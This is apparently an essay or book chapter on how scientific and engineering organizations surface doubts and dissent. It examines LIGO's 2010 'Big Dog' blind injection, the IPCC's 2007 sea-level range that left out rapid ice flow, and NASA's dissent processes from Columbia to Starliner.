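LIGO looks for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space produced by events such as the merger of two black holes. Its two detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, can sense motions of about one ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter. LIGO works closely with Virgo, a similar detector near Pisa, Italy. In 2010 nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave directly, so the physicists had never practiced on a real one.

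They practiced on blind injections instead, in which a few trusted members could secretly make the detectors respond as if a wave had passed. These members might do this once, several times or not at all, and they kept their record in a sealed envelope until the search was complete.

An early exercise showed that a search rule that protected the team against false alarms could also remove a real signal, a risk the EHT also faced with faint features. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), one planted signal arrived while the ground at Livingston was shaking. A data-quality rule excluded that period, so the signal was missing from the main list of candidates. The analysts also meant to look for strong signals in the excluded data, but before they did, they learned which signals had been planted.

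On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors picked up a strong signal, and Virgo picked up a weaker one. LIGO describes what followed in *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*. Scientists on duty recognized the rising "chirp" expected from two merging stars or black holes, and alerted telescopes that could look for an afterglow. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists called it the Big Dog. Everyone knew it might be a test, but they agreed to treat it as real.

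For the next six months, the teams tried to explain the event away. Using time shifts, as the physicists with resonant bars had done, they estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence once in 7,000 years. They found no plausible fault that could affect detectors thousands of kilometers apart. Several groups also measured the masses and position of the source. The co-chair of the review of these measurements had to make sure that any claims about the source were correct, which included organizing the search for possible errors. The co-chair recalls in *Big Dig* that the collaborations had never tested the measurement software under realistic conditions.

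The physicists wrote a paper announcing the detection, and a separate Detection Committee checked the work. All the members who voted agreed that the evidence was good enough to announce. The leaders opened the envelope on 14 March 2011, in front of 300 people in a room in Arcadia, California, and another 100 on a video link, and revealed that the Big Dog was a blind injection. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) removed it from the data before publishing the results in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*.

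### The mistakes in the test

The physicists had found the planted signal but thought it came from two black holes, when the injection team had simulated a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. The injection team's outdated software was mostly to blame. *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013) explains that the software gave the signals sent to the two LIGO detectors the wrong sign, so they did not match the one sent to Virgo, and set part of the waveform to zero. The analysts had contributed to the error in the masses because they had not yet used the most detailed waveform models. Once they allowed for these problems, they recovered the right values.

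*Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, mentions small inconsistencies and "mildly nagging worries" that remained when the members voted unanimously to publish. Some of these turned out to be symptoms of the faulty injection software. Voting yes was still reasonable, since the evidence for a signal did not depend on the source's exact position or masses. But the vote did not resolve the worries, and in a real detection similar ones could have come from a fault in the detector or the analysis. Publishing a list of the unexplained inconsistencies with the result would have kept them from being forgotten.

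The exercise also tested only whether LIGO could recognize and measure a real signal, because the injection team had imitated a real wave. It did not test whether LIGO would reject a false signal caused by an unknown fault, like OPERA's loose fiber. To test that, someone would have to plant a fault, as alignment researchers do when they build flaws into AI models for others to find.

### Doubt as part of the job

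Blind injections also changed how it felt to be skeptical. According to slides from LIGO (2017), scientists were tempted either to assume that the Big Dog was real, dream of a Nobel Prize and stay up all night working on it, or to assume that it was a test and get some sleep. Whatever a scientist believed, the possibility of an injection "gave him or her reason to doubt it".

This probably made doubts easier to raise. A LIGO member who said that the Big Dog might be false was not accusing a colleague of bad work, since everyone knew that the leadership might have planted it. Doubters at CDF and OPERA did not have this protection. But the uncertainty was hard on people. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, one analyst describes working harder than ever while wondering whether it was all a joke. If tests are too frequent, people may also start to assume that every alarm is a test.

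Harry Collins, who had earlier compared the open and closed laboratories, spent many years among LIGO's physicists and watched the exercise from inside. His book *Gravity's Ghost and Big Dog* (2013) records how seriously they argued over an event that many suspected was fake. One dispute was about the "little dogs", accidental pairs that appeared when analysts shifted one detector's record in time to estimate the background. In these pairs, the Big Dog's strong trace in one detector lined up with ordinary noise in the other. Counting them made the Big Dog look less unusual, but leaving them out meant assuming that it was a real signal, which was what the analysts were trying to prove. The members also argued over whether to call the result "evidence", an "observation" or a "discovery", and the draft paper said "evidence". The exercise let them have these arguments before there was a real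 discovery and a race to announce it.

Members still tended to doubt signals when the first real gravitational wave arrived on 14 September 2015. In LIGO's *New Territory*, a member recalls seeing an email about a loud event and immediately concluding that someone had made an injection without flagging it. The colleague he suspected soon said he had not made one. The member then assumed that the blind injection team had run a test without telling the others.

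### A test that everyone forgot

Such a doubt is easy to settle only if people keep good records of what they planted. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed LIGO's data from 2005 to 2010 with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. Noise would produce an event this convincing about once in 1.2 billion years. Only the Livingston detector was running at the time, and the original software could analyze only signals seen by at least two detectors. Neither the public list of injections nor LIGO's internal records included the event.

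Fong and colleagues became suspicious when they saw a spike in the data at almost exactly the moment of the merger. They wondered whether someone had planted a signal and cut it off too early. They checked the recorded commands to the devices that move the detector's mirrors and found the waveform, which came from a forgotten test, in the channel LIGO had used for blind injections.

Those recordings are not public. An outside group using only the published data could have found the same event, correctly ruled out noise and announced a merger that never happened. The injection team had to keep its signals secret for a few months. Later analysts needed a complete list of those signals, but the list omitted this one for almost 19 years.

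## The IPCC's 2007 sea-level projection: consensus and a risk that could not be quantified

OPERA and LIGO could each wait until they were sure before announcing anything. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has to report on a schedule, even on questions it cannot yet answer. In 2007 it could not say how quickly the ice sheets of Antarctica and Greenland might flow into the sea, so the range it published for sea-level rise by the end of the century left out any future acceleration of the ice. The IPCC stated this openly, but many readers seem to have remembered only the range.

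### How the IPCC writes an assessment

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it. Governments and other organizations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected bureau chooses a team of authors for each chapter. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. The 2007 assessment involved more than 500 lead authors and 2,000 expert reviewers, according to the IPCC's *Climate Change 2007* (2007).

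Government delegates then meet with the authors to go through the Summary for Policymakers, the part that most officials read, line by line. A sentence stays only if no delegation still objects, and the authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. The IPCC therefore has two consensus norms, one among the scientists who write a chapter and one among governments. The scientists, not the governments, decided to leave out the faster ice flow in 2007.

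### Ice that changed faster than the models

The West Antarctic ice sheet rests largely on rock below sea level, which exposes its edges to warming seas. Its disintegration could raise sea level by 3 to 6 meters over a few centuries to a few millennia, as Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues note in *Climate change prediction* (2013). In its 2001 report, the IPCC called a substantial loss of this ice "very unlikely" in the 21st century and expected Antarctica as a whole to gain ice from heavier snowfall.

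New observations soon undermined this view. *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019), a history of environmental assessments, describes satellite data showing that Antarctica was losing ice, in some places at an accelerating rate. When a floating ice shelf broke up, the glaciers behind it sped up. The models had not predicted such rapid changes. Some experts thought the changes might be temporary, while others feared the start of a long retreat. The models were too poor to settle the question.

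Brysse and colleagues list four ways the IPCC authors could have handled the risk they could not quantify. They could have used the existing models and explained their faults, or presented their figures as a probable lower bound. They could also have published several rough estimates made by simpler methods, but research on such methods was only just emerging. They chose the fourth option, which was to calculate the contributions they could estimate fairly well, mainly the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers and ice-sheet surfaces, and add a small allowance for ice flow.

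For this allowance, the chapter on projections in the IPCC (2007) report assumes that the recent contribution from faster-flowing ice, about 0.32 millimeters a year, would continue unchanged. Over 110 years that adds about 3.5 centimeters. Across six emissions scenarios, the total projected rise by the 2090s was 0.18 to 0.59 meters, relative to the last two decades of the 20th century. The table in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2007) labels these figures a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

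The authors also worked out two alternatives. If the extra ice flow grew in proportion to global temperature, it would add 0.1 to 0.2 meters to the top of the range. If the ice flow had sped up only temporarily, the projection would fall by 0.02 meters. They wrote that they could not assess the likelihood of either, and that "larger values cannot be excluded". The upward correction is at least five times as large as the downward one, so assuming no change put the projection much closer to the lower alternative.

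### A lower number and a greater worry

The 2001 report had projected a rise of 0.09 to 0.88 meters from 1990 to 2100. A reader comparing the two reports would have seen the top figure fall by almost 30 centimeters, and might reasonably have concluded that the scientists had become less worried. *Discerning Experts* reports that environmental groups feared this interpretation.

The 2001 and 2007 ranges were not directly comparable, because the IPCC had changed the end date and how it treated several uncertainties. The 2001 range had also left out uncertainty about rapid changes in West Antarctica's ice. The IPCC could treat that omission as fairly harmless because it thought a large loss of ice very unlikely before 2100. By 2007, it no longer had good grounds for thinking so, but the table still gave a range that excluded the risk.

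O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, judge that the numbers overshadowed the caveat for many readers. They interviewed scientists who studied and assessed the ice, not the officials who used the report, so they could not measure how common the misreading was. Still, the mistake is easy to make. A specialist can tell from the table's label that something important is missing, but a coastal planner may not know what "dynamical changes" are, or whether they amount to a centimeter or a meter.

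A chart by the environmental information center GRID-Arendal, *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, makes the omission visible by extending the top of the 2007 range with a paler segment for the possible extra contribution from the ice sheets. The IPCC's own wording also became plainer later in 2007, when its Synthesis Report warned that the upper values "are not to be considered upper bounds for sea level rise".

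### What the authors told interviewers

O'Reilly and colleagues based their account on IPCC documents and on long, open-ended ethnographic interviews conducted between 2008 and 2011. Michael Oppenheimer, a co-author, had taken part in the 2007 assessment and had publicly criticized its treatment of sea level, so he knew the process well but was not a detached observer.

The IPCC authors regarded the new data as the main reason they had stopped making a projection for West Antarctica. O'Reilly and colleagues accept this, but argue that the way the IPCC organized the work made the uncertainty harder to handle. Earlier reports had a chapter on sea level. In 2007 the working group divided the subject among four chapters, on observations of ice, observations of the ocean, ancient climates, and projections, and the chapter teams had new members. The authors who described the accelerating glaciers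 therefore worked on a different chapter from those who had to project sea level for 2100. Everyone involved knew about the anomaly, but no team was responsible for deciding what it meant for the past, present and future of the ice.

The IPCC's rules allowed its authors to include disputed estimates. For climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles, they showed a wide range of plausible values with probabilities. The working group on the effects of climate change gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level and stated its confidence in that range.

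None of the people interviewed about the case mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, so this does not look like the enforced agreement that Galison and colleagues warn against. O'Reilly and colleagues think the IPCC authors may have been right not to force an agreement, but add that the authors could have published the competing numbers and reported the disagreement as their finding.

The climate scientist Judith Curry, who has often accused the IPCC of overconfidence, drew a similar lesson from the study. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she found no misconduct but thought the 2007 authors should have explained what had changed since 2001 and why. She too would have included the full range of plausible scenarios. So critics who disagree about much else in climate science agreed that leaving the risk out of the range had not helped policymakers.

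### Why agreement can favor the milder figure

The wider argument began in September 2007, when Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Limits of Consensus* in *Science*. They argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then anchor on the published numbers. In their view, consensus had been valuable while governments still doubted the basic science, but governments now largely accepted it and also needed to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus may play down.

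*Discerning Experts* gives a reason why seeking agreement led to a mild conclusion about West Antarctica. Nearly everyone accepted that the ice sheet would lose most of its ice in the very long run, given enough warming, but only some thought this could happen soon. The widely shared view was therefore the less worrying one.

Requiring unanimity can lead to very different warnings, depending on what the experts must agree about. Suppose five experts put the highest plausible sea-level rise at 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 2 meters. If the group warns of a figure only when all five consider it plausible, it will warn of no more than 0.6 meters, because the least worried expert will reject anything higher. If it rules a figure out only when all five consider it implausible, it will have to leave 2 meters open, because the most worried expert considers that plausible.

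Brysse and colleagues propose that scientists also have a bias of their own, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and dispassion, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Hansen (2007), a NASA climate scientist, had complained of "scientific reticence" about sea level and attributed it partly to a fear of being slightly wrong. Brysse and colleagues object that this fear should discourage underestimates as well as overestimates, so it would not explain why errors should be mostly on the low side.

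One of their cases suggests how scientists may learn to prefer missing a danger to raising a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of the chemical responsible, but the late winter was warmer than they had expected and the hole did not form. Newspapers accused them of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had a complete story. Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which critics attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. In the calculation about a young physicist's objection, *L* is large for a false alarm, while a missed warning may do the scientist no harm for decades.

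Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those in recent IPCC reports. If he was right, the reports left out some of their authors' concerns. But this is one scientist's opinion of what his colleagues thought.

The case of the ice sheets shows that a consensus can understate a danger, but the evidence that consensus usually does so is suggestive at best. Sea level rose by 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006, while the 2001 report had projected less than 2. However, a 13-year record can contain temporary fluctuations, and some glaciologists distrusted the new ice data for that reason. Brysse and colleagues themselves report that the IPCC's first assessment projected too much warming, and that its claims about hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of a later expert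 review. In comments published by Science Feedback, which asks scientists to check claims in the media, the geologist Summer Praetorius disputes that the field underestimated climate change and describes the IPCC's long-term projections as quite accurate.

### The authors' defense

IPCC authors rejected the criticism. Their letter in Science, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several statements in *The Limits of Consensus* misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the working group to understate the risk. In later interviews with O'Reilly, IPCC authors Richard Alley, Jonathan Gregory and Susan Solomon defended the decision as the best judgment possible with the information they had.

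The IPCC authors had a good case that they had been open about what they left out. They noted the exclusion in the table itself, gave an example in the summary of the extra rise that faster ice flow might cause, and wrote that there was "no consensus" on the size of the effect. They also had reason not to give a number, since models of the key processes did not yet exist. Some of the estimates that critics later cited, as high as 2 meters, appeared only after the IPCC's deadline for new research. A precise figure without a sound method could have misled planners too, and given opponents an easy target.

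This is a better defense of leaving rapid ice flow out of the calculated range than of how the authors presented that range. They could have called 0.59 meters the top of a partial estimate, or printed the example of 0.1 to 0.2 meters beside it in the table. Neither would have required a better model. The concern had reached the people writing the summary and appeared in print, but in a form that was hard for a planner to use.

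### Reporting the worst case separately

The next assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, used better models and included a projection of Antarctic ice flow for the first time, so part of the risk could be moved into the main range. Together with other adjustments, this raised the estimated sea-level rise by 2100 by about 60 percent, according to *Discerning Experts*.

In its 2021 report, the IPCC still treated a much faster collapse as a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome, meaning that its probability is low or poorly known but its effects would be severe. For very high emissions, the IPCC gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 meters of sea-level rise by 2100, compared with the average for 1995 to 2014. "Likely" here means a probability of at least two in three. The IPCC stated separately that a rise approaching 2 meters by 2100, and 5 meters by 2150, could not be ruled out under the same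 emissions. It had low confidence in these figures because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets, which means that experts do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them. The summary's chart shows this outcome as a dashed line that rises well above the shaded ranges.

An author who thinks a rise of 2 meters very improbable can accept this wording, because they only have to agree that such a rise cannot yet be ruled out. A more worried colleague does not have to accept 1.01 meters as a ceiling. The authors still need a consensus, but on whether to rule the danger out rather than on how likely it is, which is the second rule in the example of the five experts. The 2007 wording, that larger values could not be excluded, followed the same logic but lacked the number that was the important addition in 2021.

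Part of the evidence for that number came from structured expert judgment, a method that does not require experts to agree. Each expert separately estimates a quantity and how uncertain it is, and analysts combine the answers, giving more weight to people who did well on test questions. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used this method to estimate how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 5°C. They obtained a median of 51 centimeters and a 5 percent chance of more than 178 centimeters. A report that gave only the median would have left out a possible contribution more than three times as large. The researchers recommended that planners consider scenarios in which total sea-level rise exceeds 2 meters this century.

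Reporting the extreme case separately also makes it easier to revise. *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (SciTechDaily, 2024) reports that researchers using high-resolution models concluded that a rapid collapse of Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica was highly unlikely this century. If further work supports their conclusion, the IPCC can lower the dashed line in future reports without changing the main range, which never depended on such a collapse.

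The format has its own weaknesses. "Cannot be ruled out" covers many possibilities, and a planner still has to decide how much to spend preparing for one without knowing its probability. A frightening figure may also get more attention than the evidence justifies. IPCC authors can only assess existing research, so even if they had included a separate line for rapid ice loss in 2007, they would have had very few published estimates to put on it.

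## NASA from Columbia to Starliner: what a formal right to dissent achieves

NASA's human spaceflight programs are engineering organizations, unlike the research collaborations described so far. They are a useful comparison because astronauts' lives depended on whether concerns surfaced, and because investigators published detailed accounts of what went wrong. In 2003, engineers who feared that the space shuttle Columbia was damaged could not get pictures of its wing, and seven astronauts died. NASA then strengthened its employees' right to dissent and let them take their concerns as high as the head of the agency. In 2024, it had to decide whether two astronauts could safely come home in Boeing's Starliner capsule. After a bitter argument, NASA brought the capsule back without them.

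### Requests for a picture of the wing

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. During the ascent, a piece of insulating foam weighing about 1.7 pounds broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts saw the impact on video and told program managers the next day, but the video was too blurry to show exactly where the foam had struck or what damage it had done. A hole in the wing's heat shield could destroy the shuttle during reentry.

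On the sixth day of Columbia's flight, NASA's contractors set up a Debris Assessment Team with more than 30 members, including Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Rocha (2011), in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, recalls that the team could not find out which group of managers it reported to. Nor did anyone tell it whether the debris strike was "in-family", a problem NASA had met before and understood, or "out-of-family", something new.

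The engineers wanted the Defense Department or another outside agency to photograph the wing in orbit. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Rocha wrote to managers in his engineering directorate. He warned that without better images, estimates of the damage might range from acceptable to "horrible", with no way to narrow the range. People of some rank also wanted another picture: Robert Page, who led the group that examined launch photographs, and two shuttle managers, Wayne Hale and Lambert Austin.

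Program managers turned down every request for images. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for them, heard of none, and stopped an approach to the Defense Department. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the program's leaders had decided the foam was only a maintenance problem long before any analysis began. Managers told the board that they could not have done anything about the damage, although they had never studied the question. The engineers had to show that they needed the images, which they could not do without seeing the damage.

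When Rocha learned that the program did not want outside help, he wrote a second email but never sent it. In the email, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later printed, he called the decision wrong and close to irresponsible, and reminded his intended readers of the NASA posters that told employees to speak up about anything unsafe. He later explained that he had not wanted to go over his managers' heads. He has also wondered whether the team should have filed a "chit", a written request that would have forced an official reply.

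The Debris Assessment Team presented its analysis on 24 January. The team had used a model based on impact tests with much smaller debris. It mentioned the uncertainty but wrongly concluded that the shuttle could return safely. Rocha now thinks the engineers overlooked a simple calculation. From the weight and speed of the foam, they could have estimated a force of thousands of pounds, which a panel on the wing's leading edge could not have withstood. The refused request for images was therefore not the only reason the analysis failed, though even with this calculation the team would not have known whether the foam had hit such a panel.

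Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February. Rocha believes nobody will ever know whether better information could have saved the crew. The shuttle could not reach the International Space Station, and its astronauts had no repair kit for the wing. But a NASA study for the board concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have been able to rescue them if managers had recognized the danger early enough.

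### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had already studied the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, wrote most of the Columbia report's eighth chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume. She explains both accidents with two ideas, normalization of deviance and structural secrecy.

Normalization of deviance happens when people gradually accept an anomaly as normal because it keeps occurring without disaster. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of Challenger's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but on several flights it eroded them. Each time, engineers studied the damage, found reasons to think enough safety margin remained, and accepted the risk for the next flight. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after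 launch, killing its crew of seven.

NASA came to accept the loss of foam in much the same way. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), the chapter Vaughan largely wrote, reports that foam may have come off on every shuttle mission. On 10 percent of the flights with visible evidence, it had come off the same part of the tank as the piece that hit Columbia. The safe landings of the earlier shuttles were weak evidence that the strikes were harmless. If each large strike had a 10 percent chance of destroying the shuttle, ten shuttles in a row would still survive such strikes about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

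Vaughan's other idea, structural secrecy, is that an organization's layers and divisions can keep people from seeing how serious a problem is, even if nobody means to hide it. On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The most senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the dispute. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that Marshall staff tended to solve problems without involving managers at other centers, including those they officially reported to.

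Normalization of deviance is easier to recognize after an accident than before one. The shuttle program listed 5,396 hazards and rated 4,222 of them as critical, so its managers could not have stopped flying whenever one of these worried somebody. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board calls the foam a weak signal compared with the risks of the engines and boosters. But it criticizes managers for relying on past success when they could have done tests, and that criticism would have been just as valid if Columbia had landed safely.

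### Safety specialists on the program's budget

NASA already employed people to challenge decisions like these. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident had recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office but did not give its head that authority, and safety staff still got much of their funding from the programs they were supposed to oversee. Government auditors objected to this in 1990. When Columbia flew in 2003, a program could still decide how much safety work to "buy" from a NASA center. At Johnson, one official represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters on safety, which made him responsible for independently assessing his own work.

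NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, and it had an anonymous system for reporting safety concerns. But the board's interviews showed that employees had difficulty getting dissenting views up the hierarchy, and the shuttle program's safety specialists had mostly stayed silent. Employees therefore had permission to object before the accident, as the engineer Rodney Rocha knew from NASA's safety posters, but they lacked someone outside the program with the expertise and authority to take up an objection.

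The board found better arrangements in the US Navy's nuclear reactor program, which had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The engineers in charge of technical requirements do not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Leaders encourage minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, they must examine the proposal critically themselves. Managers therefore have reason to treat silence as a gap in the review, whereas shuttle managers could take it as reassurance.

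The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center, gives the US Air Force a similar independent check on whether rockets are ready to launch. According to the board, the Air Force's expendable rockets had a 2.9 percent probability of failure, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. Independent checking probably explains only part of this gap, because military and commercial customers may also use different rockets and pay for different amounts of testing.

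### Technical authority and formal dissent

The board recommended that NASA establish a technical authority with control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a set of slides from a NASA seminar, the agency first planned to appoint individual experts with warrants from headquarters. It later moved to a system in which engineering and safety staff work alongside the managers of every project but have separate funding and report to different people. Medical staff have a similar role on questions of health.

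At the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, for example, a project's lead systems engineer is also its engineering technical authority. The engineer works with the project manager every day, but gets this authority through a separate chain that runs from the NASA Administrator through the chief engineer and the center's director to the heads of the center's engineering branches. A project manager who dislikes the engineer's advice cannot cut the engineer's funding in response. The engineering and project management chains meet near the top of the agency, where someone still has to weigh safety against schedule.

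The technical authorities also run the formal dissent procedure, which NASA called Dissenting Opinion until 2020. It is meant for substantive disagreements with a decision that an employee believes is not in NASA's best interests. For example, if a project manager decides to fly with a valve that an engineer considers unsafe, the engineer first tries to settle the matter within the project. If that fails, she notifies the technical authority, and the two sides agree on a written description of their dispute. Each side then gives its view of the risks and consequences, and they identify exactly where they disagree.

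Someone with authority over the issue then decides. If the engineer still disagrees, she can take the dissent to the next level, and eventually to the Administrator. The technical authority must treat her fairly throughout, make sure the necessary data are available, and document the outcome. NASA forbids retribution against anyone who files a dissent, whatever their seniority.

This procedure would have helped Rocha in 2003. He would have had a contact outside the shuttle program, and going over his managers' heads would have been an approved step. His managers could ignore an email, but they would have had to answer a formal dissent with their reasons for refusing the images. The procedure also gives dissenters a more independent appeal than CMS does, because a physicist who loses an argument at CMS must take it to a committee that helped choose the reviewers.

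However, the rules require a dissenter to bring a well-supported argument based on data. Rocha could have argued that the team needed images, but without them he would have struggled to show that the wing was unsafe. A formal dissent must also be about a decision, so an engineer who thinks a discussion is heading in a dangerous direction cannot file one until a manager decides something, which may happen only hours before a launch.

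Some engineers also don't use the procedure when they could. Hyde and colleagues use "churn" to describe technical disputes that drag on without being settled. They say it happens most often when a program has accepted a risk and people still strongly disagree, but nobody has filed a formal dissent. The ban on retribution reduces *L*, the earlier calculation's term for what someone loses by raising a mistaken objection, but it can do little about a colleague's irritation or an engineer's fear of looking foolish in front of the Administrator.

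After Columbia, the head of engineering at Johnson joined the Mission Management Team, and engineers could raise concerns through anonymous forms, an ombuds office or a direct email to senior managers. Rocha welcomed these changes, but by 2011 he thought managers were already inviting dissenting opinions less strongly than before. He observed that managers listen to everything just after an accident and less as time passes.

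### Starliner's thrusters

NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The companies would own their spacecraft and NASA would buy flights, so NASA had less control over the design than it did with the shuttle. It wanted two companies so that it could still reach the station if one spacecraft was grounded. SpaceX's Dragon began carrying crews in 2020, while Boeing's Starliner fell years behind.

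Thrusters failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. According to Aerospace America, NASA's current Administrator, Jared Isaacman, told reporters that the investigations had often stopped before finding the cause, and that in some cases a failure had been accepted as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then agreed to fly astronauts without determining whether the thrusters could get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. This looks a lot like the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found in the Challenger case.

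Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched in Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a stay of eight to 14 days. As the capsule approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent more than two months working out whether the astronauts could return in the same capsule.

Ground tests showed that a Teflon part inside the thrusters swelled in the heat and blocked the propellant. Engineers could not tell how much use would make a thruster fail, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. The capsule landed in New Mexico two weeks later, and Wilmore and Williams came home on a Dragon in March 2025.

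The people who objected to returning the crew in Starliner had prevailed. The capsule landed safely, and NASA officials said none of its problems on the way down would have harmed the astronauts. But one of the crew module's thrusters failed during the descent, and losing the only remaining backup would have killed anyone on board. The decision to return the capsule without the crew was reasonable given what NASA knew in August, even though the astronauts would probably have survived.

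### Meetings that people dreaded

NASA appointed an independent team to investigate the mission in February 2025 and published the team's report a year later. The team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, and its report runs to 312 pages, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). The findings included an erosion of trust between NASA and Boeing (Michigan Public, 2026).

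Leaders of NASA's Commercial Crew Program and Boeing kept signaling that they accepted the risk and were ready for Starliner to leave the station. Many colleagues thought this premature. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, reproduces an interviewee's recollection of people saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Some interviewees suspected that experience with the shuttle had shaped the leaders' attitude. Shuttle crews often had no other way home, so managers were used to accepting the risks of return. In 2024, however, the astronauts could wait on the station for a Dragon.

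Staff from the space station program and flight operations felt that the program undervalued or ignored their views. So did the technical authorities, whom NASA had appointed after Columbia to make sure that managers heard such concerns. The report concludes that "organizational silence" arose because leaders seemed to have already made up their minds. The program's own staff felt overwhelmed by input from outside, according to SpaceQ's (2026) summary of the findings.

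The meetings discouraged people further. They had no published agenda, so employees attended all of them in case one produced the decision on the crew's return. Interviewees described yelling, and Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that people berated safety engineers while their microphones were muted. Some felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. According to Roulette (2026), NASA officials also hesitated to challenge Boeing because they feared it might leave the program.

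One interviewee told the investigators, "There wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams." NASA had had a formal dissent process for years, but that process lets someone at NASA appeal a NASA decision. Here the Commercial Crew Program, the space station program and Boeing had overlapping roles. It was unclear which of them had the authority to decide, and an engineer cannot easily appeal a decision without knowing who has the authority to make it.

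### Conflicting accounts of the same summer

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent body that Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, had given a much more favorable account in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The report says that the technical authorities "had an appropriate voice" and that senior leaders were closely involved. It also praises NASA for demanding proof that the return would be safe, rather than expecting dissenters to prove that it was dangerous. The later investigation contradicts the report on all three points.

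The panel's members had attended flight readiness reviews and talked with senior managers, so they probably saw the process at its most orderly. The investigators also heard from lower-ranking engineers, which makes their report better evidence of how people felt about speaking up. Timing may also explain some of the difference. The investigators found that meetings became more productive later in the mission, after Boeing changed some of its personnel and senior leaders recognized that they should have been more involved. The technical authorities could therefore have felt ignored in June but had real influence in August.

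Outside observers had missed trouble at NASA before. In 1996 the same panel concluded that a new contract for running the shuttle had not created unacceptable risks, but three years later another review warned that cost-cutting was eroding the program's ability to manage risk. With Starliner, the panel did notice that NASA and Boeing had not made clear who was responsible for what.

Isaacman's criticism should also be treated with some caution. He blamed his predecessors for failing to step in, and he is not a neutral judge of Boeing. He has long criticized the company and has twice flown on SpaceX's Dragon as a paying customer. The interviews are stronger evidence than his speeches, but they are recollections from people who already knew the outcome, and their anger does not show that the program leaders' technical arguments were wrong.

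### Nothing yet to dissent from

It is unclear whether anyone filed a formal dissent over Starliner. Rumors of dissents circulated in the summer of 2024. At a mid-August briefing, NASA officials said the agency had not yet agreed on what to do, so there was nothing to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, NASA's chief of safety, recalled that managers had asked people whether they had enough data to decide, and that most had said no. After the decision, officials described it as unanimous.

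If that account is right, engineers had no way to dissent formally for most of the dispute. They spent weeks in meetings where they thought the leaders had already chosen, but NASA had made no official decision that they could appeal. When NASA did decide, it chose what the objectors wanted. They would have had better opportunities to dissent before the launch, when NASA accepted the unresolved problem with the thrusters. The safety panel also could not find out how NASA came to waive a backup requirement for the crew module's thrusters, one of which later failed during the descent.

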